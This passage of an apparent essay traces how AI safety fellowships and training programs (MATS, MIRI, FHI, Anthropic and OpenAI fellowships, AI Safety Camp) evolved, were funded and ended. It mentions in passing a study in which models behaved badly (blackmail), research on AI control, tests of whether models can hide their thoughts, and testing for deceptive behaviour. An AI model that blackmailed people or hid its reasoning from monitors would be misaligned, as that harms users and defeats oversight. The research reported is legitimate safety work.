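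At the 2026 rates, four months of stipend and computing cost about $127,000 per fellow. If 35% of fellows join Anthropic, that is roughly $360,000 per hire, not counting mentors' time. This would be expensive for recruitment alone, but the money also pays for the fellows' research.

### More fellows and more subjects

Anthropic offered about 32 places in the cohort starting in October 2025, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Fellows Program 2025* (2025). The 1.6% acceptance rate in Larkin's directory refers to this cohort and comes from *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers*, which reports 32 participants from more than 2,000 applications and therefore treats 1.6% as an upper limit. Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* gives the same numbers of participants and applications. The rate is secondhand, since Anthropic's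 own 2026 advertisements don't include one, but the number of participants matches the number of places the company had announced beforehand. The rate may not apply to the larger cohorts that followed.

Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need a PhD, published papers or previous experience in machine learning, and says that successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. The *Roadmap*, however, estimates from anecdotal evidence that the typical person accepted by a full-time safety fellowship already has a first-author paper at a top machine learning conference or something equally impressive. With about 60 applicants for each place, someone without a paper can still get in, but probably needs other strong evidence of ability.

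By early 2026, Anthropic's program lasted four months, paid $3,850 a week and provided about $15,000 a month for computing. More than 200 people had taken part by that autumn. Anthropic had moved beyond its original focus on mid-career people, and in September USC Viterbi (2026), the engineering school of the University of Southern California, recommended the program to students about to graduate.

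The larger change was that fellows could work on subjects other than safety. In June 2026, Anthropic listed five workstreams: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts. Fellows in reinforcement learning might build training tasks related to safety, or tasks to make Claude, Anthropic's AI model, better at something in their own area of expertise. Anthropic called some of the fellows' projects "capabilities-focused", meaning they aimed to make the models more powerful.

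In June, Anthropic described the program's purpose as developing "AI research and engineering talent" and looked for people motivated by making AI safe and beneficial for society. Five months earlier, it had presented the program as a way to accelerate safety research and had looked for people motivated by catastrophic risks. The program now covered more than safety, so the broader wording was accurate, but having been an Anthropic fellow no longer showed that someone had worked on safety.

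Applicants used a single portal and could state which workstreams they preferred, but Anthropic considered them for all five by default. It said it was working on separate applications for safety and capabilities. Constellation handled recruitment, ran the Berkeley office and supported the safety and security fellows, while Anthropic supported the capabilities fellows itself.

In 2023, critics of MATS worried that some of its trainees would end up making AI more powerful. Anthropic's fellows can now do this kind of work during the fellowship. The fellowship might draw few people away from safety, because an engineer who joins the reinforcement learning stream may have intended to do capabilities work anyway. The risk is greater for applicants who care about safety but would accept any place they were offered.

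### OpenAI's fellowship

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship on 6 April 2026 as a pilot running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. The company sought outside researchers, engineers and practitioners, including people from social science and privacy as well as computer science. The priorities included testing models for safety, overseeing AI agents and preventing severe misuse. Fellows receive a monthly stipend, computing support and an OpenAI mentor, and are expected to produce substantial work such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. They can work remotely or at Constellation, alongside fellows from other programs.

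OpenAI gives fellows credits for its public API but no access to its internal systems. This makes the fellowship safer for the company and easier to offer to outsiders. It also limits what fellows can study. They can test how a released model behaves, for instance, but can't inspect how OpenAI trained it or examine a model the company has kept private.

The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the fellowship on social media hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow. Farrow reported that OpenAI had dissolved two of its safety teams, one working on superalignment (keeping systems much smarter than people under control) and one preparing for AGI. He also reported that the company no longer listed safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings.

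OpenAI can't have designed a five-month program in a few hours, though it could have chosen when to announce it. Whether the fellowship could make up for the loss of an internal team matters more than the timing, and it is hard to see how it could. Fellows may do good research, but they stay for less than five months, study the systems from outside and have no authority over what OpenAI releases.

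### Residencies for senior people

In autumn 2026, Anthropic opened a residency for professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and senior engineers who want to move into AI research. Anthropic argued that, as models improve, AI research increasingly depends on choosing worthwhile questions and planning research around them. Experienced people from other fields can often do this already, even if they know little about machine learning. The residency therefore includes talks, regular meetings with a mentor and time for private study.

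Placements last six weeks, three months or six months, and pay at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000. In Britain the range is £265,000 to £375,000, according to Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026). Even the shortest placement pays at least $40,000, more than twice what MATS paid its fellows for all of summer 2026. Residents work with frontier models and have their own computing budgets. Anthropic prefers them to come to its San Francisco office, whereas fellows work elsewhere. Possible mentors include Evan Hubinger, a former MIRI intern and the only mentor in the MATS pilot.

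Because the placement is so short, much of the benefit probably depends on what the resident does next. A professor could learn enough in six weeks to decide whether to change fields, but would struggle to finish a serious research project in a new one. Anthropic says it wants residents to be able to continue in AI research full-time afterwards, at Anthropic or elsewhere. Applications closed on 22 November, so nobody yet knows how many residents will continue.

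A related Anthropic program, the *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, is less directly about safety. It pays experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law $100,000 to $167,000 to spend four months with the company's research teams. Fellows use Claude on open problems in their own fields and design tests and training tasks to improve its reasoning there. They can also use Anthropic's internal tools for evaluating models. Better reasoning about ethics or policy could help with safety, but it would also make Claude a more useful product.

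### How company programs differ from independent ones

| | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Anthropic Residency | MATS fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 months | Nearly 5 months | 6 weeks to 6 months | 10–12 weeks, usually followed by an extension |
| Pay | $3,850 a week | Monthly stipend | $350,000–$500,000 a year, pro rata | $1,250 a week in 2026, plus housing and meals |
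| Models and computing | Mainly public models; about $15,000 a month | API credits; no internal systems | Frontier models; a dedicated budget | About $2,000 a week for computing |
| Choice of question | Mentors pitch ideas; fellows choose and shape them | Research with a mentor, within OpenAI's interests | Anthropic's researchers outline the problems | Usually within a mentor's stream |
| Intended result | Public work, such as a paper | Paper, benchmark or dataset | Readiness for full-time AI research | Paper or project |

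Money and the prospect of a job are clearer advantages of a company fellowship than access to secret models, which ordinary fellows at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly don't get. Anthropic's weekly stipend in 2026 was about three times that of MATS, although MATS's free housing in Berkeley or London narrows the gap.

AI companies can also influence what MATS fellows research. Most fellows work on something their mentor has proposed, and the mentor may well work for an AI company. The applicant who joined OpenAI's stream at MATS in autumn 2026, for example, had an OpenAI mentor without taking part in OpenAI's own program. Larkin also lists advisers to the MATS Residency from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the AI security institutes of Britain and the United States. But a MATS applicant can choose among mentors from many organisations, while an Anthropic fellow can choose only among Anthropic's.

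Both companies want fellows to publish. Most of the experiments use public models, so the companies have less confidential information to protect than in research by employees, and other people can check the results. However, neither company explains in its announcement who decides when a fellow wants to publish something the company would prefer to keep private.

Company programs are harder for some foreigners to join. Anthropic can't sponsor visas for its fellows, who must already have the right to work full-time in the United States, Britain or Canada and must live there during the program. MATS, by contrast, can sponsor visas for its fellows in Berkeley.

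### Can a company train its own critics?

The case for company fellowships is strongest for someone who has already spent a year or two moving between short programs. The fellowships pay enough to live on comfortably, provide more computing power than most newcomers could afford, and give fellows regular advice from people who work on leading models. They may also lead to a permanent job. The companies fund the fellowships themselves, which adds to what the field's few large donors provide.

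The worry is that AI safety needs people who will examine these companies critically, and the companies now choose and train many of the candidates. In its January 2026 advertisement, Anthropic looked for people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic". Someone who thinks the company should not be building such powerful systems is less likely to apply. Fellows choose among questions that Anthropic's staff have suggested, and may learn to see the problem as their mentors do. Refine's organiser made a similar complaint about MATS in 2022, but MATS's mentors came from several organisations.

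Fellows who want a job at the company also have a reason to be less frank. In 2019 Arthur Milchior found it hard to speak frankly at a MIRI workshop because he was applying to work at MIRI. Anthropic fellows who want an offer are in much the same position, since they have four months to earn one and more than a one-in-three chance of getting it.

People who already have jobs at these companies have to consider their employers too. At the end of October 2025 Joe Carlsmith, whose work was on the AGI Safety Fundamentals reading list, left Open Philanthropy for a job at Anthropic helping to design Claude's character. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) gives some of his views on safety-focused people working for AI companies. He wrote that he was speaking only for himself but had shown the essay to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it.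 That doesn't mean anyone asked him to change it.

Anthropic has not answered this objection directly in its announcements, but it said in 2024 that developing AI safely required a diversity of perspectives, and it says it has helped many more fellows find safety work at other organisations than it has hired. OpenAI describes the research it supports as independent, which is true in the sense that fellows are not OpenAI staff, but they depend on the company for mentoring and funding.

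The blackmail experiment is better evidence for the companies' side. Anthropic supported and publicised a study in which its own models, as well as its competitors', behaved badly, so fellows can clearly publish unwelcome findings about AI systems. But Anthropic has long argued that such systems are dangerous, and a finding that supports this argument is easier for it to accept than criticism of its own decisions. A project on whether Anthropic released a model too soon would better test how much freedom fellows have.

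Someone who wants to study the companies' conduct would probably be better off in an independent program, with a mentor who doesn't work for one of them. But even after MATS raises its stipend for 2027, it will pay less than half of what Anthropic paid its fellows in 2026.

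## How did the research on offer follow the field's agendas?

Between 2015 and 2026, most of the research that entry programs offered moved from mathematics to experiments on language models. MIRI's summer fellows studied how an ideal agent would reason. When MATS started in 2021, it also focused on theory, but by early 2024 half of its scholars' presentations involved interpretability. Applicants for its winter 2027 cohort could choose from seven tracks, including biosecurity and founding new organisations.

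### Ideal agents, 2015 to 2019

The problems MIRI taught came from Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. It covers agents that reason reliably, agents whose mistakes people can correct, and how to specify what an agent should value. MIRI worked mostly on reliable reasoning. By Malo's account, in 2015 MIRI made more progress than expected on logical uncertainty and less than expected on correcting agents' mistakes, and it gave specifying values a low priority. MIRI originally called the agenda "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests" and changed the title to make clear that other approaches were possible.

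Decision theory, another part of the agenda, includes the question of what an agent should do when others can read its code. Andrew Critch proved a result about this in 2015. Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Each program reads the other's code and cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Otherwise, it betrays.

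Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves the apparent circularity of each program's choice depending on the other's. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If P has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and both programs cooperate. No opponent can exploit them, because they never cooperate without a proof. Real programs have to stop searching eventually, but Critch showed that the argument still works if they search for long enough.

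In 2016 Scott Garrabrant reconciled MIRI's two approaches to logical uncertainty with a method called logical induction. It treats probabilities as prices in a betting market and sets them so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

By 2019 the summer program particularly suited people interested in embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. In textbooks, an agent is outside its world, like someone playing a video game, but a real agent is smaller than its world, runs on hardware that the world can damage, and may meet copies of itself. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) collected the posts from that year's writing day. Without needing to train a model, John Wentworth wrote about markets and logical induction, among other topics, and Donald Hobson wrote about logical counterfactuals,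 the subject of Garrabrant's disproved conjecture of 2015.

### Theory about trained systems, 2021

MATS originally stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars". The organisers gave *Risks from Learned Optimization* and Paul Christiano's work on "inaccessible information" as examples of the theory they had in mind. Christiano's work concerns the problem that an AI system may know things that people cannot check. Training can reward answers that people recognise as correct, but when people cannot tell whether an answer is correct, it may reward answers that only sound right. Scholars in the trial wrote their posts on problems like this.

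The subject had therefore already changed since MIRI's first summer program, from agents that someone could define mathematically to trained systems, whose goals nobody wrote down. But the scholars still worked without experiments. One reader of the announcement was more interested in the alignment of present-day systems.

### Looking inside language models, 2023–24

Within two years, Evan Hubinger, who had supervised the theory trial alone, was supervising experiments. In summer 2023 his scholar Nina Panickssery worked on steering Llama 2, a language model that Meta had released for anyone to use. The method starts with pairs of texts that differ in one behaviour, such as agreeing with a user or disagreeing. For each pair, the researcher subtracts the model's internal values for one text from its values for the other. The average difference is a vector *v*. While the model writes, the researcher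 then changes its internal values *a* at one layer:

*a* → *a* + *αv*

A positive *α* increases the behaviour and a negative one reduces it. The paper won an award in 2024 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

Neel Nanda's scholars that winter studied interpretability more directly. One of their techniques was the sparse autoencoder, which tries to separate the concepts that a network mixes together in its internal values. A second, simpler network learns a long list of directions and rewrites each set of internal values *x* as a combination of a few of them, *x̂*. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

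‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ|*fᵢ*|

Here *fᵢ* is the amount of direction *i* in the combination. The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, and the second penalises using many directions at once. If training goes well, some directions correspond to things a person can recognise, such as text in French.

Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that 52% of the presentations at the end of that winter's program featured interpretability. Nanda's scholars could have given at most about a third of these, since he took ten of the 63 scholars into the main phase.

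The MATS organisers wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets" and decided that interpretability, now half the portfolio, made up too much of it. They planned to reduce its share, add mentors in AI governance and set up an advisory board to help choose mentors. The following summer, MATS had at least four governance mentors. Its technical scholars also worked on subjects other than interpretability, including manipulation by language models trained on user feedback.

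### Experiments and policy, 2025

One team at the tenth AI Safety Camp, in early 2025, returned to MIRI's old interest in probabilities. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* describes how they tested whether language models change their estimates correctly when they see new evidence. Bayes' theorem says how the odds between two hypotheses, A and B, should change after evidence E:

P(A|E) / P(B|E) = [P(E|A) / P(E|B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

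The team at the camp measured how closely models from five families followed Bayes' rule. Under this rule, a model that considers two authors equally likely to have written a text should give the first author 80% if the next sentence is four times as probable coming from the first. Larger and more capable models followed the rule better. The team could measure the probabilities that existing systems assigned, whereas MIRI's researchers had asked in 2015 what probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign.

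Other programs offered more work on policy. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists Aytunç İlhan and Brandon Sayler in the technical governance group. İlhan's project was on the governance of AI chips, while Sayler combined several benchmarks to try to forecast when AI agents would reach particular abilities. Technical governance is the study of the tools that rules depend on, such as ways of measuring what a model can do or checking who owns powerful chips.

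Pivotal also offers technical governance, alongside technical safety, policy, and research on the overlap of AI and biology. Most of its fellows write a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages, according to *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*.

### Seven tracks, 2026

MATS added two tracks for autumn 2026, one on biosecurity and the other on founding and field-building. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists these streams for winter 2027:

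| Track | Streams | What fellows work on |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 34 | Experiments on models, including interpretability, evaluations and AI control |
| Policy and governance | 11 | Rules and institutions for advanced AI, and the means of enforcing them |
| Biosecurity | 9 | Detecting pathogens, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and testing biological AI models |
| Founding and field-building | 6 | New AI safety organisations and programs |
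| Theory | 6 | The mathematics and philosophy of agency, alignment and safe reasoning |
| Strategy and forecasting | 4 | How AI development may unfold, and when |
| Systems security | 4 | Protecting the hardware and software that AI runs on |

Many streams belong to more than one track, so these 74 entries represent 56 streams. For example, seven of the nine biosecurity streams also count as empirical.

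In one biosecurity project on SPAR's spring 2026 list, a researcher at SecureBio, a nonprofit that also has a stream at MATS, wanted participants to improve software that searches samples of genetic material for sequences resembling a virus. The software was meant to recognise engineered pathogens that have little in common with natural ones. The founding track has less to do with research. A fellow there might develop a new organisation or training program, and the mentors include Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact and Oliver Habryka of Lightcone.

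MIRI's own projects changed as much as anyone's, and its recent work on technical governance would have been largely unfamiliar to a fellow in 2015. On SPAR's list, Aaron Scher of MIRI offers a project on how an international agreement to halt AI development could monitor chip production. In another, participants examine whether limiting the connections between groups of chips could help countries check that others are keeping to an agreement. Robi Rahman, also at MIRI, asks whether monitors can distinguish AI training from scientific computing or cryptocurrency mining when the owner is trying to disguise it. MIRI also planned a small fellowship in this kind of work for early 2026. *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* (yams, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) describes eight weeks of mostly remote research at $1,200 a week, with the first week set aside for choosing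 a project from a list.

### Who the mentors were

MATS listed 17 mentors for the winter of 2022–23. They included Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, and three people who had been on MIRI's staff or among its paid associates in 2015: Andrew Critch, Stuart Armstrong and Vanessa Kosoy. None of these four was among the 15 mentors listed for the following summer. The new names included Ethan Perez of Anthropic, Lee Sharkey, who works on interpretability, and Jeffrey Ladish, who studies how AI could help hackers. Kosoy returned in the winter of 2023–24. Rocket and colleagues name 23 mentors for that winter, 16 of them new, but give the total as 20 in their summary, perhaps because they count some teams once there.

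Nanda, Victoria Krakovna and Richard Ngo, who now has a stream in the theory track, are the only three of the 17 mentors from 2022 on the winter 2027 list under their own names. Alex Turner's group is listed as Team Shard. Others may still be mentors but unnamed, because the list now includes organisations such as Anthropic, Redwood Research, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour) and the British government's AI Security Institute. Many applicants for 2027 will apply to a team at a possible employer rather than choose a person as applicants did in 2022.

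The program's name changed along with the mentors. In 2022 and early 2023 it was "SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars". By the winter of 2023–24 the organisers had dropped SERI and added an ampersand, making it "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars". Under the new name, scholars could work on aligning machine learning systems or on theory, rather than only on the theory of alignment. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) still spelled the name out this way, but participants are now called "fellows", so the S no longer has an obvious meaning. The page that introduces the seven tracks uses only the initials.

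### Counting the projects

In December 2026 Pranjal Garg, who had been applying for AI safety research posts for several months, tried to describe the whole range of projects in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. Garg collected projects and mentor streams from the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and labelled each with research themes. Garg regards a project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn, and wanted to see what the field as a whole was prioritising.

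Comparisons based on these lists are limited because the lists show only what mentors offered, not what participants chose or finished. A stream at MATS may lead to several projects, while an entry at SPAR is a single project, so counting each as one item gives SPAR too much weight. SPAR's spring 2026 list has 137 entries, against 56 streams at MATS for winter 2027. The labels also depend on judgement. Someone who works on AI control might label a test of whether models can hide their thoughts as control research, while someone else might label it interpretability.

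SPAR labels its projects by topic, and a project can have several labels. Of the first 50 projects on its spring list, 18 had at least one label for governance or policy, five had the label for mechanistic interpretability, and five had the one for biosecurity. These shares are only a rough guide to the full list, because SPAR may not have put the projects in random order. Still, interpretability's 10% is far below its 52% share of presentations at MATS two years earlier. Part of the gap comes from differences between the programs, since SPAR's remote format makes it easy to offer policy research, and MATS offered hardly any in 2024.

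### Why the subjects changed

The arrival of capable language models best explains when programs moved towards experiments, since programs with very different mentors and budgets made the same move. AI Safety Camp had little money and few senior advisers, yet its teams were soon testing language models too. PIBBSS recruited people from other sciences, but *Retrospective PIBBSS Fellowship 2024* lists advances in mechanistic interpretability among the program's strong results. One mentor called a fellow's work "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp".

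The shift came partly from new mentors replacing old ones and partly from individual researchers changing their projects. Hubinger went from pure theory to steering Llama 2. In 2017, Dylan Hadfield-Menell offered CHAI's first interns projects on how a robot could work out what a human wants. By 2026 he was at MIT and had systems on which he could test much the same question. At SPAR that year, he proposed a benchmark of how well language models infer a user's goals over a conversation, with human performance for comparison.

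Some of MIRI's researchers, however, had moved towards machine learning well before GPT-3, so language models were not the only cause. MIRI (2016) announced in its August newsletter that half the research team would work on a new agenda about advanced machine learning systems, while the rest continued with agent foundations.

Mentors' interests explain more of the difference between programs at any one time than employers' needs do. In late 2021, Anthropic and Redwood Research wanted engineers, but MATS's only mentor, Hubinger, offered theory rather than training in coding.

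One mentor's change of mind can also affect many newcomers. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind (December 2025), explains that their team had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now chose problems that mattered for making AGI go well and looked for measurable progress on them. Two of the eight, Nanda and Josh Engels, have streams at MATS for winter 2027, and a third, Callum McDougall, founded ARENA. Newcomers are likely to learn the new approach from them whether or not the rest of the field agrees with it.

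The organisers of MATS select the mentors, who then select the participants. In 2023–24 the leadership asked how much a mentor's agenda would reduce the risk of catastrophe, what trusted experts thought of it, and whether it could lead to a completely new approach. They also considered what the mentor would do without MATS, since someone at a university with plenty of good students might not need it.

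Funders influence the research on offer indirectly. Rocket and colleagues explain that the number of scholars MATS could support depended on its funding, which depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about that round's mentors. A mentor whom funders disliked could therefore reduce the number of places, even if nobody ever told MATS what to study. It is harder to argue that funders caused the main shifts, because Open Philanthropy paid for both the theory trial of 2021 and the far more experimental program that followed. It had also been funding biosecurity for about a decade before MATS added a track on it, so money for the subject was clearly not enough, whereas AI systems that could help with biology were a newer development.

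Employers' demand is the hardest influence to isolate. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates that more than 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do empirical work, as do most of the teams at fellowships. Programs probably both train people for the available jobs and recruit mentors from among existing researchers, and either would explain this similarity. When Redwood or Anthropic runs a stream, the mentor and the possible employer are the same organisation.

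The employers' explanation fits the founding track badly. MATS introduces the track by arguing that AI safety is increasingly short of organisations, which is a reason to create employers rather than train people for existing ones. The explanation fits the governance track better. At MATS's career fair in early 2024, the pattern of interest in employers was much the same as the previous summer, except for new interest in government organisations that had not existed at the time of the earlier fair. The British one later supplied several of MATS's mentors.

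The programs' files probably contain better evidence. MATS accepted about half of its candidate mentors for summer 2025. If the rejected candidates proposed mostly the same subjects as the accepted ones, the mix of research mainly reflects what senior people wanted to do. If MATS rejected many theory or policy proposals, the preferences of the organisers, their advisers and their funders mattered more.

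### Did the programs narrow the field?

A program as large as MATS can change the field by choosing its mentors. Rocket and colleagues worried about this publicly. They estimated that AI safety had about 500 technical researchers, so a single cohort of 60 equaled 12% of the field. If half of each cohort learned interpretability, many of the next mentors would be interpretability researchers, and they would choose scholars who suited them.

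Selection can also narrow the range of people admitted. In the winter of 2023–24, 40% of the scholars MATS accepted had a perfect score on its programming test, compared with 15% of applicants. Two mentors accounted for a disproportionate number of the accepted scholars with lower scores. MATS used the test only for streams that ran experiments, so it should not have kept out mathematicians who applied for theory. But the number of experimental streams was growing, which would have given prospective applicants a reason to prepare for experimental work.

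The small size of MATS's theory track supports this complaint. The track has six of the program's 56 streams, and four of those also count as empirical, which leaves only Ngo's and the Alignment Research Center's as purely theoretical. A newcomer who wants to prove theorems about ideal agents, as the fellows of 2015 did, has fewer obvious options within the largest program. None of the first 50 projects at SPAR was mainly about proving theorems either.

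Theory's share of places has fallen, but the number of theory places may not have. With one or two fellows per stream, six theory streams in each of three cohorts a year would provide 18 to 36 places. MIRI's summer program had 31 fellows in 2019, and they stayed for about two weeks instead of three months. This comparison is rough, because other cohorts may have fewer theory streams and many of the fellows will also run experiments. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, leads one of the theory streams with Orr Paradise.

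People who want to do theory can also look beyond MATS to the fellowship run by Iliad, which supports mathematical research on alignment. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* puts it in the most competitive group of research programs, along with PIBBSS, MATS and the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships, though the author admits that the placements are "somewhat vibes based". A specialist program also avoids having to compare mathematicians with programmers, since all its applicants want to do the same kind of work.

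The range of subjects has grown since 2015, when MIRI ran the only substantial program and taught its own agenda. A newcomer in 2026 could study chips, viruses, the legal status of AI systems or the internals of language models. The range of methods within technical research may not have grown, because so many projects are now experiments on the language models available. If future systems work very differently, some of those results will be of little use, which is a good reason to keep a few people working on questions that don't depend on any particular design.

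Some theorists now test their ideas on the same models. Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, whose MATS stream is in both the theory and empirical tracks, study processes with a hidden state that an observer must infer from visible symbols. An ideal observer keeps a set of probabilities for the possible states and updates it with each symbol. Researchers can calculate the pattern these sets form when plotted as points, and the same pattern appears inside small networks trained on the symbols. In spring 2026 Xavier Poncini, of the research group Simplex, offered a SPAR project to test whether a prompt alone could produce the pattern in a full-sized language model.

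## Why did some programs end, and what replaced them?

Several training programs for newcomers closed because of changes at their hosts and funders. MIRI gave up the research it had been hiring for, Oxford University closed FHI, a large donor went bankrupt, and some organisers decided that other work mattered more. There is no sign that any program closed for lack of applicants. MIRI's summer program and FHI's Research Scholars Programme, for example, both had far more applicants than places. Other programs survived by moving to a new organisation, often under a new name.

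### The research behind MIRI's workshops

MIRI and CFAR held their last AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops in early 2020. The pandemic then made residential workshops impossible for most of that year, and MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports that the organisation had largely moved to more rural areas in March.

By December MIRI also had less reason to restart AIRCS. The program had found programmers for an attempt, begun in 2017, to build AI on new foundations so that it would be easier to align than today's neural networks. Nate Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work, partly because progress was slow compared with how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Soares did not know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or they had done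 the work badly. Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved on to new experiments.

In October 2021 Anna Salamon of CFAR said that AIRCS had not resumed after vaccines became available mainly because this research had ended. Without MIRI, CFAR would have needed a new sponsor and a new purpose. In 2023 MIRI still had no workshops planned but had not ruled out more.

Lack of money doesn't explain the decision. MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020, and felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser.

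The MIRI Summer Fellows Program apparently ended after its fifth run, which MIRI (2019) announced for August 2019. MIRI's review of 2020 doesn't mention the program, and there seems to be no public explanation of why it ended. The pandemic would explain its absence in 2020, but not in every summer since.

The failed project is also a weaker explanation for the end of the summer program than for the end of AIRCS. The summer program dealt mostly with theory that MIRI was willing to discuss in public, and some of that theory was going well, with enough material to fill two weeks. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel were developing infra-Bayesianism, which deals with how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered.

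A likelier reason is that MIRI had stopped trying to grow. MIRI later wrote that it had scaled back its ambitions for alignment research in 2021 and 2022 while it reconsidered its strategy. It would therefore have had little use for 30 possible recruits every August. Its leaders were also pessimistic about most of others' alignment proposals that they had seen, so they could hardly have taught those as promising alternatives.

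MIRI researcher Evan Hubinger provided some continuity after the summer program ended, though nobody set out to replace it. In 2020 he began individually mentoring two newcomers, Adam Shimi and Mark Xu. The next year he was the only mentor in the MATS pilot. Shimi later ran Refine.

MIRI resumed training people when it had new work to recruit for. Its 2026 technical governance fellowship was meant to identify people it might hire full-time, according to Granted AI, a site that lists grants.

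### Oxford closes FHI

FHI opened in 2005 with an initial term of three years and lasted 19. In its closing statement, FHI blames growing administrative difficulties with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. In 2020, the faculty began barring FHI from raising money or hiring. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

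This account comes mostly from FHI's side. In a statement that *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)* quotes from a philosophy blog, the university called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers but gave no reason. Sandberg (2024) gives a long insider's account in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. The freeze may not have been aimed at FHI at first, since a former staff member recalled that the whole university paused hiring when the pandemic began.

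The Research Scholars Programme was especially exposed to the freeze because it consisted of two-year jobs. Open Philanthropy had paid for more scholars in May 2020, so the programme did not lack money. That August, *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* (Hadshar, 2020) announced that applications were open for a third cohort. If FHI's dates are right, the freeze either began later that year or allowed some exceptions.

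That round seems to have been the last. Scholars who started in spring 2021 would have finished in spring 2023, some months before the faculty's decision about contracts. So the program probably ended when FHI could no longer hire, about a year before FHI closed. FHI has not given a separate reason.

The six-week summer fellowship stopped earlier. FHI announced that it would not take applications for 2021 and invited people to join a mailing list to hear when applications reopened. The freeze may have been the cause, but the organisers' lukewarm review of the 2020 fellowship also gave FHI little reason to run it again in a difficult year.

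Much of FHI's research continued elsewhere. The Centre for the Governance of AI, for example, became an independent organisation, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. The training took longer to reappear. MATS announced its residency in August 2026, six years after FHI last advertised for scholars, and the residency is meant for people with more experience than many of FHI's scholars had. For most of those six years, new graduates who wanted two salaried years to look for a research question had no obvious place to apply.

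### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and other leaders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It planned to give at least $100 million in its first year to AI safety and other work on the long-term future. In November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX could not pay them. The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, less than nine months after the launch, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

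Because of the collapse, some grantees never received money they had been counting on, including $6.6 million for Redwood Research. Others might have to return grants they had already received, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover, or "claw back", earlier payments to repay the people it owes.

AI Safety Camp had the second problem. According to *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, the organisers set aside $255,000 in case FTX's administrators asked for it. In June 2023 they also had to freeze a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator left, and the other two, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, ran the ninth camp as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but could spend it only on participants' stipends.

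Remmelt and Linsefors (January 2024) warned in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that they had no savings left to run another camp. The camp then under way had 130 participants in 26 projects, according to AI Safety Camp. One donor had given €5,000, and five others had offered a total of $7,000 through Manifund, a crowdfunding site. Manifund would return the $7,000 unless the organisers raised another $21,000.

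The camp was inexpensive for a program of its size. The organisers estimated that a minimal camp would cost $58,000, so the money set aside after FTX's collapse would have paid for four. A full version with three staff and stipends would have cost $313,000. Demand had stayed about the same, with 229 people applying to join teams in 2022, 219 in 2023 and 222 in 2024.

### Why other funders did not step in

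Ellen gave several explanations. Open Philanthropy's grant programs favoured university courses and schemes that selected highly talented young people, while the camp deliberately accepted a wider range, so the organisers had mostly not applied. In early 2023 they asked Open Philanthropy to replace the FTX money, but it declined. At least one other training organisation had the same experience. Ellen had also publicly criticised Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies, and thought this had not helped.

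Two other funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, had relied on the same evaluator to assess the camp. He was too busy to look at it properly, but guessed that most of the projects would not interest him. A small organisation can lose two of its few possible funders this way.

Commenters on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* also disagreed about the camp's quality. One thought it more than 30% likely that the funders had a good reason for declining, and others pointed to the short list of published papers. Critics doubted Ellen's judgement of research because he had promoted controversial arguments that nobody can make AGI safe. Ellen conceded that some of the posts he had shared were not polished enough to guide readers through the argument.

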